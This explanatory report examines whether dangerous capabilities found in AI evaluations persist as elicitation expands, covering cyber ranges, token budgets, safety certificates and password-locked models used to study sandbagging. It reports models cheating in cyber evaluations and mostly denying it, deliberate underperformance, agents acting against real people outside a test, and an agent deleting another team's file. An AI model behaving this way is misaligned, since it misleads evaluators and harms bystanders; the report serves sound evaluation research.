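# Do dangerous capabilities found in AI evaluations persist under expanded elicitation, and what can a safety certificate establish?

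## Capability findings, safety claims and the effect of adding elicitation

Developers of large AI models, government institutes and independent testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Evaluators must not carry out the harmful act itself, so they use proxy tasks, such as multiple-choice questions on laboratory methods or a practice network to break into. They then compare the score with a capability threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes this threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Companies and governments rely partly on such results when they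 decide on releases (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

A system's score on a capability evaluation can depend heavily on elicitation, which is any procedure meant to draw out what the system can do, such as rewording the prompt, sampling many answers, supplying tools, allowing longer runs, or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark. Project Naptime, a research effort, then gave the same model new scaffolding, which is software around the model that supplies tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several.

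The logic is easier to follow with a harmless task such as the knight's tour, in which a chess knight visits all 64 squares of the board exactly once. Finding a tour takes some skill, but checking one takes a few minutes and no skill. Suppose a regulator considered this ability dangerous and wanted to know whether a certain model has it. An evaluator could simply ask the model for a tour, tell it to work step by step and look out for dead ends, or give it a small program that tests each move.

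### Two claims about one set of procedures

Call the collection of procedures, each with its budget of attempts and computing time, the elicitation set, $E$. Two claims about the model are then possible. The existential claim is that some procedure in the set succeeds, and the universal claim is that every procedure in it fails:

$$\exists e \in E:\ e \text{ succeeds} \qquad\qquad \forall e \in E:\ e \text{ fails}$$

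The capability claim, that at least one procedure in a set succeeds, is the negation of the safety claim, that all of them fail. Exactly one of the two is therefore true for any given set.

A single witness is enough to establish the existential claim. A witness is a recorded run that shows the capability, together with the procedure that produced it, and that someone else can check. In this example, it is a list of 64 squares with the prompt and settings used to produce it. The universal claim requires an account of every procedure in the set, including those nobody has run. Software verification has the same asymmetry. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) treats the safety of a program as a statement about every input and every number of steps, which one finite run can refute.

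Now let the evaluators add procedures, so that the old set $E$ lies inside a larger set $E'$. Two lines show what carries over:

1. If some $e$ in $E$ succeeds, that same $e$ belongs to $E'$, so some procedure in $E'$ succeeds.
2. If every procedure in $E'$ fails, then every procedure in $E$ fails, because all of them belong to $E'$.

The existential claim travels from the smaller set to the larger one and the universal claim only from the larger to the smaller. One new procedure that works is enough to block the opposite direction in both cases. A claim has persistence if, once true, it stays true when the set grows. So the finding "this model can produce a knight's tour" persists, and the finding "none of our methods got a tour out of it" need not. (The Łoś–Tarski theorem in logic is the general result behind this.)

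The proof rests on assumptions that evaluators cannot take for granted. One is that the system stays the same, which depends on where one draws its boundary. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, distinguishes two natural choices. If the system is the bare model, prompts and tool outputs are inputs, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) and so creates a different system. If the system is the whole product, including its prompt template and tools, even swapping a tool creates a different system. Anyone who counts fine-tuning as elicitation therefore has to state the claim relative to the starting weights, as "a tour can be obtained from these weights with this much training." That claim does not establish whether the training uncovered an old skill or taught a new one.

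The old procedures also have to remain available. If a company withdraws the move-testing program from its website, the new set of procedures no longer contains all of the old set, and the finding may no longer hold for ordinary users. It still holds for a thief who has a copy of the weights and recreates the program.

Finally, the success has to be real. Successes produced by a faulty grader or a leaked answer key are not evidence of capability, and Bengio and colleagues note that models can often get multiple-choice questions right through shortcuts. Rechecking the witness guards against these false successes. Failures can't be checked this way, since a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging. A model that can find tours can easily submit an invalid one, but a model will hardly ever submit a valid one without that ability. Mahran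 proves more generally that a system that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can act as though it drew fewer, but a system that draws too few cannot act as though it drew more. No behavioural test can distinguish a capable model from a weaker one that it imitates exactly.

### A worked example

Suppose the regulator sets the danger threshold at a success rate of 0.50, so that a procedure "succeeds" if it yields a valid tour at least half the time. The plain request works at a rate of 0.10 and the step-by-step prompt at 0.30, so the universal claim that no procedure in the set succeeds is true of these two. Adding a third procedure, which uses the move-testing program and reaches 0.60, makes the claim false of the larger set, even though the model has not changed.

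Next, the evaluators keep the program and add a long manual of chess strategy. The manual distracts the model, and the rate drops to 0.20.

| Elicitation set | Success rates | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, step-by-step prompt | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus the program | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus the program with the manual | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

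The highest rate can rise or stay put but never fall, because the larger set still includes every old value. Writing $r(e)$ for the rate of a procedure,

$$\max_{e \in E'} r(e) \ \ge\ \max_{e \in E} r(e).$$

The average, by contrast, can fall when a procedure is added. It rose with the third procedure and fell with the fourth. The newest procedure's score is an even less reliable guide. An evaluator who assumed that more effort always gives a better measurement, and published only the last result, would report 0.20 and clear the model.

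Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success above the threshold. If the evaluator runs the step-by-step prompt twice and keeps any valid tour, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, assuming the attempts are independent. Seven independent attempts at the plain request give $1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$. The original two procedures looked safe only because each allowed one attempt, so a procedure's definition has to include the number of attempts allowed.

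These are true long-run rates, but evaluators see only estimates. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the best true rate, so if a procedure ranks first by a narrow margin, evaluators should do a new batch of runs before treating its record as a witness.

### Four meanings of "persist"

The question "does the capability persist?" can mean several things. The two-line proof covers only the case where evaluators test the same system and add new procedures while keeping the old ones. In that case, a genuine capability finding still holds.

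Replacing one procedure with another is different from adding one. The set containing only the program and the set containing only the program with the manual are separate, and neither contains the other. Switching from the first to the second lowered the rate from 0.60 to 0.20, and the reverse switch would have tripled it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that omits its elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation used affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than the model version did.

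If the developer retrains the model or adds safety training, an earlier demonstration of a capability shows only what the old version could do. The new version may have lost the capability or become better at it, and new tests are needed to find out. The procedure that worked on the old version is an obvious one to try first.

A repeat of the same run may also fail. With a true success rate of 0.60, a single repeat fails 40% of the time, and three repeats all fail about 6% of the time ($0.4^3 = 0.064$). Such failures do not refute the original result, because the first tour is still valid. Mahran counts the random seed, the number that steers a model's sampling, as part of the input, so two runs with different seeds are two different tests. A long series of failed repeats would not invalidate the tour either, but it would cast doubt on the claim that the procedure reaches 0.50.

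### Capability and propensity

Besides what a model can do, evaluators want to know what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines these as systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases or stylistic preferences. One of its examples is a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours a certain age or gender, and so makes poor assignments it could have avoided.

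Capabilities and propensities also call for different mathematics. Test theory commonly gives the chance of success on a task as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply the chance changes with ability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one that rises past a lower limit and one that falls past an upper limit, which leaves a band of good levels between them. They imagine a system that likes red things and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds 200, only a strong liking does.

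A propensity is a rate over some range of situations, so like the average in the table, it can rise or fall when the range widens. Prompts also shift it. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest using system prompts to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3 to locate it on a given trait. The claim "this model tends to decline" therefore cannot be expected to persist unless it also specifies the situations and the prompt.

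This matters for safety because evaluators can easily mistake a refusal for an inability. If a model refuses nine out of ten requests for chess puzzles and solves the tenth, it is still able to solve such puzzles. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, scores hazardous knowledge separately from resistance to misuse because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. A claim that a model will *never* misbehave is also universal, because it covers every situation. Barnett and Thiergart apply this to honeypots, staged situations in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. A model that does harm in a honeypot has shown a bad tendency, but one that does no harm may have recognised the test.

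### Certificates and the absence of a capability

Programmers know this asymmetry from Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all $2^{54}$ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

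Taken literally, the remark is too strong. As Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, if a function has few enough inputs, tests can cover all of them and prove that it has no bugs. The same applies to elicitation. If $E$ has three procedures with fixed budgets and fixed seeds, running all three settles the universal claim for $E$, but not for procedures outside $E$.

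A safety certificate is a statement, backed by checkable evidence, that a named system lacks a named dangerous behaviour within a stated scope. When a certificate rests on elicitation, its scope is the elicitation set, so it can be true even if the set leaves out a method that elicits the behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a behaviour discovered only after the system's release. A certificate limited to requests in plain English could have been correct the whole time.

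The right scope depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for human misuse it need only cover what people can get the system to do, so evaluators must be better at eliciting capabilities than attackers are. Evaluators may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training. A misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had found, and Barnett and Thiergart see no adequate test for that case. Shah and colleagues aim for about as much elicitation as a motivated attacker would carry out, but concede that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount is an open question. In practice, developers may not justify their choice of scope at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks because it listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tools as its methods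 without connecting them to what attackers would try.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. Navaie proposes that researchers make their safety claims easy to audit instead of pursuing certification. This argument seems right for certificates that rest on testing alone and claim unlimited scope, but it does not rule out certificates that have a narrower scope or rest on other kinds of support.

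Dijkstra's own remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. This sometimes works for AI models. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), gives what it calls a trivial example. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cannot process audio, and anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude this without testing it. Rewording the prompt or sampling a million answers would not give it that ability. Someone could still attach an audio component and retrain the model, so the certificate would have to specify the model as it stands.

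## Cyber evaluations rerun with larger budgets and better tools

Cybersecurity provides much of the evidence on what happens when evaluators enlarge an elicitation set, partly because success is easy to check. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a model succeeds if it finds and submits a string of characters hidden in a target system. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model has to complete many steps in a row in a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run both at several budgets, measured mainly in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

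### Longer runs

Evaluators usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens or turns (rounds of action and response). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this limit seldom mattered for older models, because they soon lost track of their work or got stuck after a mistake. AISI and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, reran some of their private tasks on models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run so that the model could continue once the full record was too long for it to read at once.

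Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. If the same trend held, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Runs at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, though the expense adds up for an evaluator who has to repeat many tasks.

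Part of the gain is mechanical, because a higher token limit keeps every success recorded under a lower one and can add successes from longer runs, provided the limit doesn't change how the model behaves before reaching it. The size of this gain depends on how many tasks need long runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks, and compared its length with the time a skilled person would need. On the fitted trend, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on one of them may mean only that the run ended too early.

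AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure seems to be an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite is 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

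### Where scores level off

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point at which extra tokens stop helping, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They read the results for every smaller budget off the same long runs, counting a run as a success from the moment it first produced a correct answer. A curve drawn this way can rise or stay flat but can't fall. They measured its slope at the largest budget as

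$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y(t)$ is the success rate, in percent, after $t$ tokens. They treated the curve as flat if $g$ was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

On 71 CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, a model counted as improving if as few as two of its 355 runs (five per task) first succeeded in the second half of the budget.

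On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the gains from going beyond the usual budget varied widely:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
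| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering are small partly because the starting budget was already large. AISI's July account starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the benchmark's small usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and that answers to medical questions are hard to check this way. McFadyen and colleagues, more cautiously, note that a different scaffold might still raise the scores. They used one simple scaffold throughout and regard their results as a lower bound.

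### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes ten attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, each with 100 million tokens. Three attempts completed the whole attack, which no model had done before, and the average attempt completed 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

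No model in AISI's tests completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens could therefore have correctly reported that no run completed the attack. With a limit of 100 million, that claim would have been false. Later failures, however many, would not disprove the finding that Mythos Preview can complete the attack. But that finding applies to small, weakly defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

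Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. These results should not be credited to better elicitation, because the system itself had changed. It is also unclear how much better the new version was at The Last Ones, since two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

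The most recent range results also compare different systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, covers a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through the network. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs show what the models can do without them, but do not establish that a member of the public could get the same help from the released product.

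### Repeated attempts

The calculation for repeated chess attempts works for any success rate. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |

The first Mythos Preview version fully solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, five more attempts would have about an 83% chance of producing at least one full solution. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance for five attempts anywhere from about 29% to more than 99%. Such counts can also shift easily. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 2 of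 10 attempts, while AISI's May account gives 3 of 10.

Attempts are independent if the result of one does not change the chances of the next. Assuming this is reasonable when evaluators reset the range before each new run. The assumption may fail badly against a real network, where one clumsy attempt can alert the defenders and make every later attempt harder. Attempts can also share a cause of failure. For example, if a required tool is missing from the test environment, every run will fail.

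The formula also goes wrong if $p$ is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Its average is 0.50, so the formula gives 0.999 after ten attempts, but the model still solves only half. Real benchmarks contain a similar mixture. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate was 0.417 with the long run and 0.606 with the ten shorter ones, while the formula would give 0.995. The formula's figure is too high both because the questions differ and because each shorter run had only a tenth of the tokens.

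Splitting a budget into shorter runs replaces one procedure with another, so the score can fall. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who adds ten short runs to the long one keeps any success from the long run, but needs enough budget for both.

### Feedback, tools and scaffolding

A model can also make several attempts within one run and learn from its mistakes. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers, success rose on all five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points if the model learned whether each one was right, and 9.3 if it did not. These attempts are not independent, so the formula doesn't apply to them. Whether an evaluation should include such feedback depends on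 the threat. People can see at once whether a program works by running it, but they usually have no one to tell them whether a model's expert judgement is right.

Tools add actions that the model could not otherwise take, and a scaffold controls what the model sees and when it tries again. Project Naptime, described in the previous section, is a strong example, with a gain that Shah and colleagues put at up to 20-fold. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists other options, such as prompts that break a task into parts, or several copies of a model that criticise each other's work. It also repeats a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that such techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That estimate is of historical interest, since the models of that time could make little use of long runs.

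Evaluators sometimes have to take a tool away. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, but in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people outside the exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and then tightened controls on internet access. As with the withdrawn chess program, earlier successes that depended on open access still show what an attacker with that access could do.

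### When longer reasoning lowers the score

More compute can also make answers worse. McFadyen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gema and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, as evidence that longer runs can hurt performance, and they found something similar in their own data. When they counted only a model's first or last answer in the runs without feedback, instead of its best one, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. But on SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

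These results do not refute persistence, because the better score from the shorter run still counts towards the maximum, as with the distracting chess manual. But the largest budget does not always give the highest score, so an evaluator who tests only the longest setting may miss a capability that a shorter run would reveal.

To use a model's best answer, a person has to recognise it. In a CTF task, the hidden string shows which answer is correct. In medicine, a user may see five plausible answers and not know which is right, so a score based on the best of five overstates what that user can obtain. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose among the answers, and on some benchmarks this recovered much of the difference.

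### Witnesses that turned out to be false

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cyber evaluations. It counted a run as cheating if the model broke the rules or left the scope of the task, for example by searching online for a published solution. All five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), puts the share of runs with an attempt to cheat at 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs) and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, with the other three models in between.

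Extra attempts also give a model more chances to cheat. If each run independently has a 7.8% chance of containing an attempt to cheat, ten runs have a 56% chance of containing at least one. An evaluator who counts every run that ends with the right string as a success will collect more false successes as the number of attempts grows. AISI staff check the runs behind its published results by hand, which is sensible because neither questioning the models nor reading their written reasoning caught every case.

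Such a case does not refute persistence either, because the original success was not real and so never established the capability. But deleting the run is not evidence that the model lacks the capability. A model that looked up the answer might also have been able to work it out, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected when models exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by breaking into the test software may have demonstrated a different dangerous skill.

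Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Scores ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using. These scores measure a tendency to cheat in particular situations, so they can't be used as the share of false successes in a cyber evaluation. But they vary so much between models that an evaluator who compares unchecked cyber scores may be comparing the models' tendency to cheat rather than their capabilities.

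Contamination, where a model has seen the test problems or their solutions during training, is harder to spot because the run itself looks valid. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave this as one reason for abandoning a widely used test in which models repair real software. A model that remembers a repair can produce it again, so the narrow claim that it can output this repair persists. But the run is not evidence that the model can repair software it has never seen.

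The same audit found an error in the opposite direction. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82, according to Useful Machines, a site about AI products. Some of the tests rejected repairs that worked. In those cases the grader discarded proof that the model could solve the problem, and a report that no attempt succeeded would have been wrong. The 59.4% covers only problems that o3 had trouble with, where faulty tests are likely to be more common than in the whole benchmark.

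OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it for similar flaws. Faulty tests can also distort budget curves. If a test rejects every correct answer, more tokens will never raise the score, and the curve will be flat, just as it would be if the model had reached the limit of its ability.

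### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". They consider requiring evaluators to put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than an attacker probably would. They reject this rule as likely too conservative and a poor use of effort that could improve safety in other ways. Barnett and Thiergart, by contrast, demand that evaluators be better than attackers at eliciting capabilities.

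The disagreement depends on how well evaluators can predict attackers. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a technique discovered after release may show that the safeguards were too weak. AISI adds that budgets out of reach today will become affordable as tokens get cheaper. Matching today's attackers therefore seems adequate only if the developer retests as prices and techniques change, and can still restrict the model when a new test succeeds.

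AISI is trying to replace the guess about attackers with a measurement by defining "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows. This would guard against stopping too early, but a model that stops solving new tasks under one scaffold may solve more under a better one. AISI also keeps some budgets small so that it can compare models over time, though such budgets can be far too small to support a safety claim. Its May estimates used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and without that limit the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

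Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. At $60 per run, a 5% success rate means an average of $1,200 per success, which many criminals could afford. Real attacks may cost more, because a failed attempt can lose the attacker access to the network. Still, the calculation makes a success-rate threshold more meaningful, because the resulting cost can be compared with what attackers can afford.

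Developers' own rules are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy that elicitation resources should be extrapolated to match what attackers would have in each threat model. The reviewers gave this policy 75% for matching elicitation to attackers, but asked what resources the developer assumed those attackers had and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

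## Password-locked models: whether fine-tuning finds a hidden capability

Unlike extra tokens, better tools and repeated attempts, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it may bring out an ability that the model has but does not show under any prompt the evaluators try. One possible reason the ability stays hidden is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, distinguish sandbagging that researchers instruct or train a model to do from sandbagging that can emerge from what the model learned in training. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, write that developers could also cause it by accident, for instance through a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

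To test whether fine-tuning solves this problem, researchers need models with hidden abilities that they already know about.

### The 2024 experiment

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built password-locked models by training each one on good answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that did not. The finished model did well with the password and imitated the weaker model without it. Acting as evaluators who did not know the password, the researchers then fine-tuned the locked model and compared its new score with its score when given the password.

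They say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if at least one reasonable prompt makes the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt can tell the model to translate like a professional, but it must not supply the skill itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary. A capability that the model possesses is *hidden* from anyone who does not know a prompt that works.

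| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Source of good demonstrations | Effect of fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (3,837 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Close to the password score; one demonstration often recovered most of it |
| Mathematics (12,500) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | The same |
| Explaining errors in code (3,726) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations | Large gain from few demonstrations, but well short of the password score |
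| Multiple-choice questions (15,439) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers | Close to the password score after a few hundred demonstrations |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, so these were small models.

Multiple-choice questions probably needed more demonstrations because each answer carries little information. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so 512 answers carry at most 1,024 bits (128 bytes), which is less than a single written-out solution to a coding problem contains.

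The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models overtook Llama-7B but stayed below the scores they got with the password, however many answers they saw. The researchers note that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

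Demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in others. Training on 512 examples from a single area of mathematics worked as well as training on examples from all areas. This usually held even when each area had its own password, though the results for multiple-choice questions varied by subject.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but no demonstrations. One version ran for 50 rounds. In each, the model answered 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors. It worked much less well in mathematics, because Pythia-1B was so bad at it that a model imitating it hardly ever produced a correct answer to reinforce. A round of 640 answers contains about 13 correct ones if the success rate is 2%, but if the rate is one in 10,000,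 about 94% of rounds contain none. Training on a few mediocre demonstrations first often helped, because it raised the initial success rate.

The locks may have been easier to remove than ones that arise naturally. In a toy experiment, very small models that had learned the locked behaviour from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they deliberately trained the strong behaviour into their models, which may have made it unusually easy to elicit.

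### Tests of 2025 and 2026

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested the same idea on larger models in a game between two teams. One team produced five models, two of which had been made to underperform on some tasks, and the other team had to identify those two. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task from a stronger model restored full performance on that task. For one of the two models, the researchers showed this only after the game, because the second team had run out of time.

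Even with fine-tuning, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. Ordinary models also sometimes improved, so a gain did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging without first trying to prove it exists. For each task, the team kept the stage of training with the highest score, which may overstate the gain.

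Later work gives less reason to expect that a small number of demonstrations will recover a hidden ability. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two password-locked versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. They also tested "circuit-broken" versions, which were trained further to make the hidden ability harder to recover. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs for the two methods that involve training.

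| Procedure | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training only selected internal components | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning all the weights did far worse on the locked models than putting five examples in the prompt. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across runs on the locked base model. In a related experiment, going from four to sixteen demonstrations made the results steadier. The poor result is consistent with the 2024 experiment, in which multiple-choice questions needed hundreds of demonstrations. It also shows that readers can conclude little from a report that a model was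 fine-tuned unless the evaluator gives the number of demonstrations and the spread between runs.

A method that leaves the weights unchanged can do as well as fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, edited the internal signals of eleven locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while the models were answering. They measured recovery as the share of the gap that the edit closed:

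$$R = \frac{s_{\text{elicited}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

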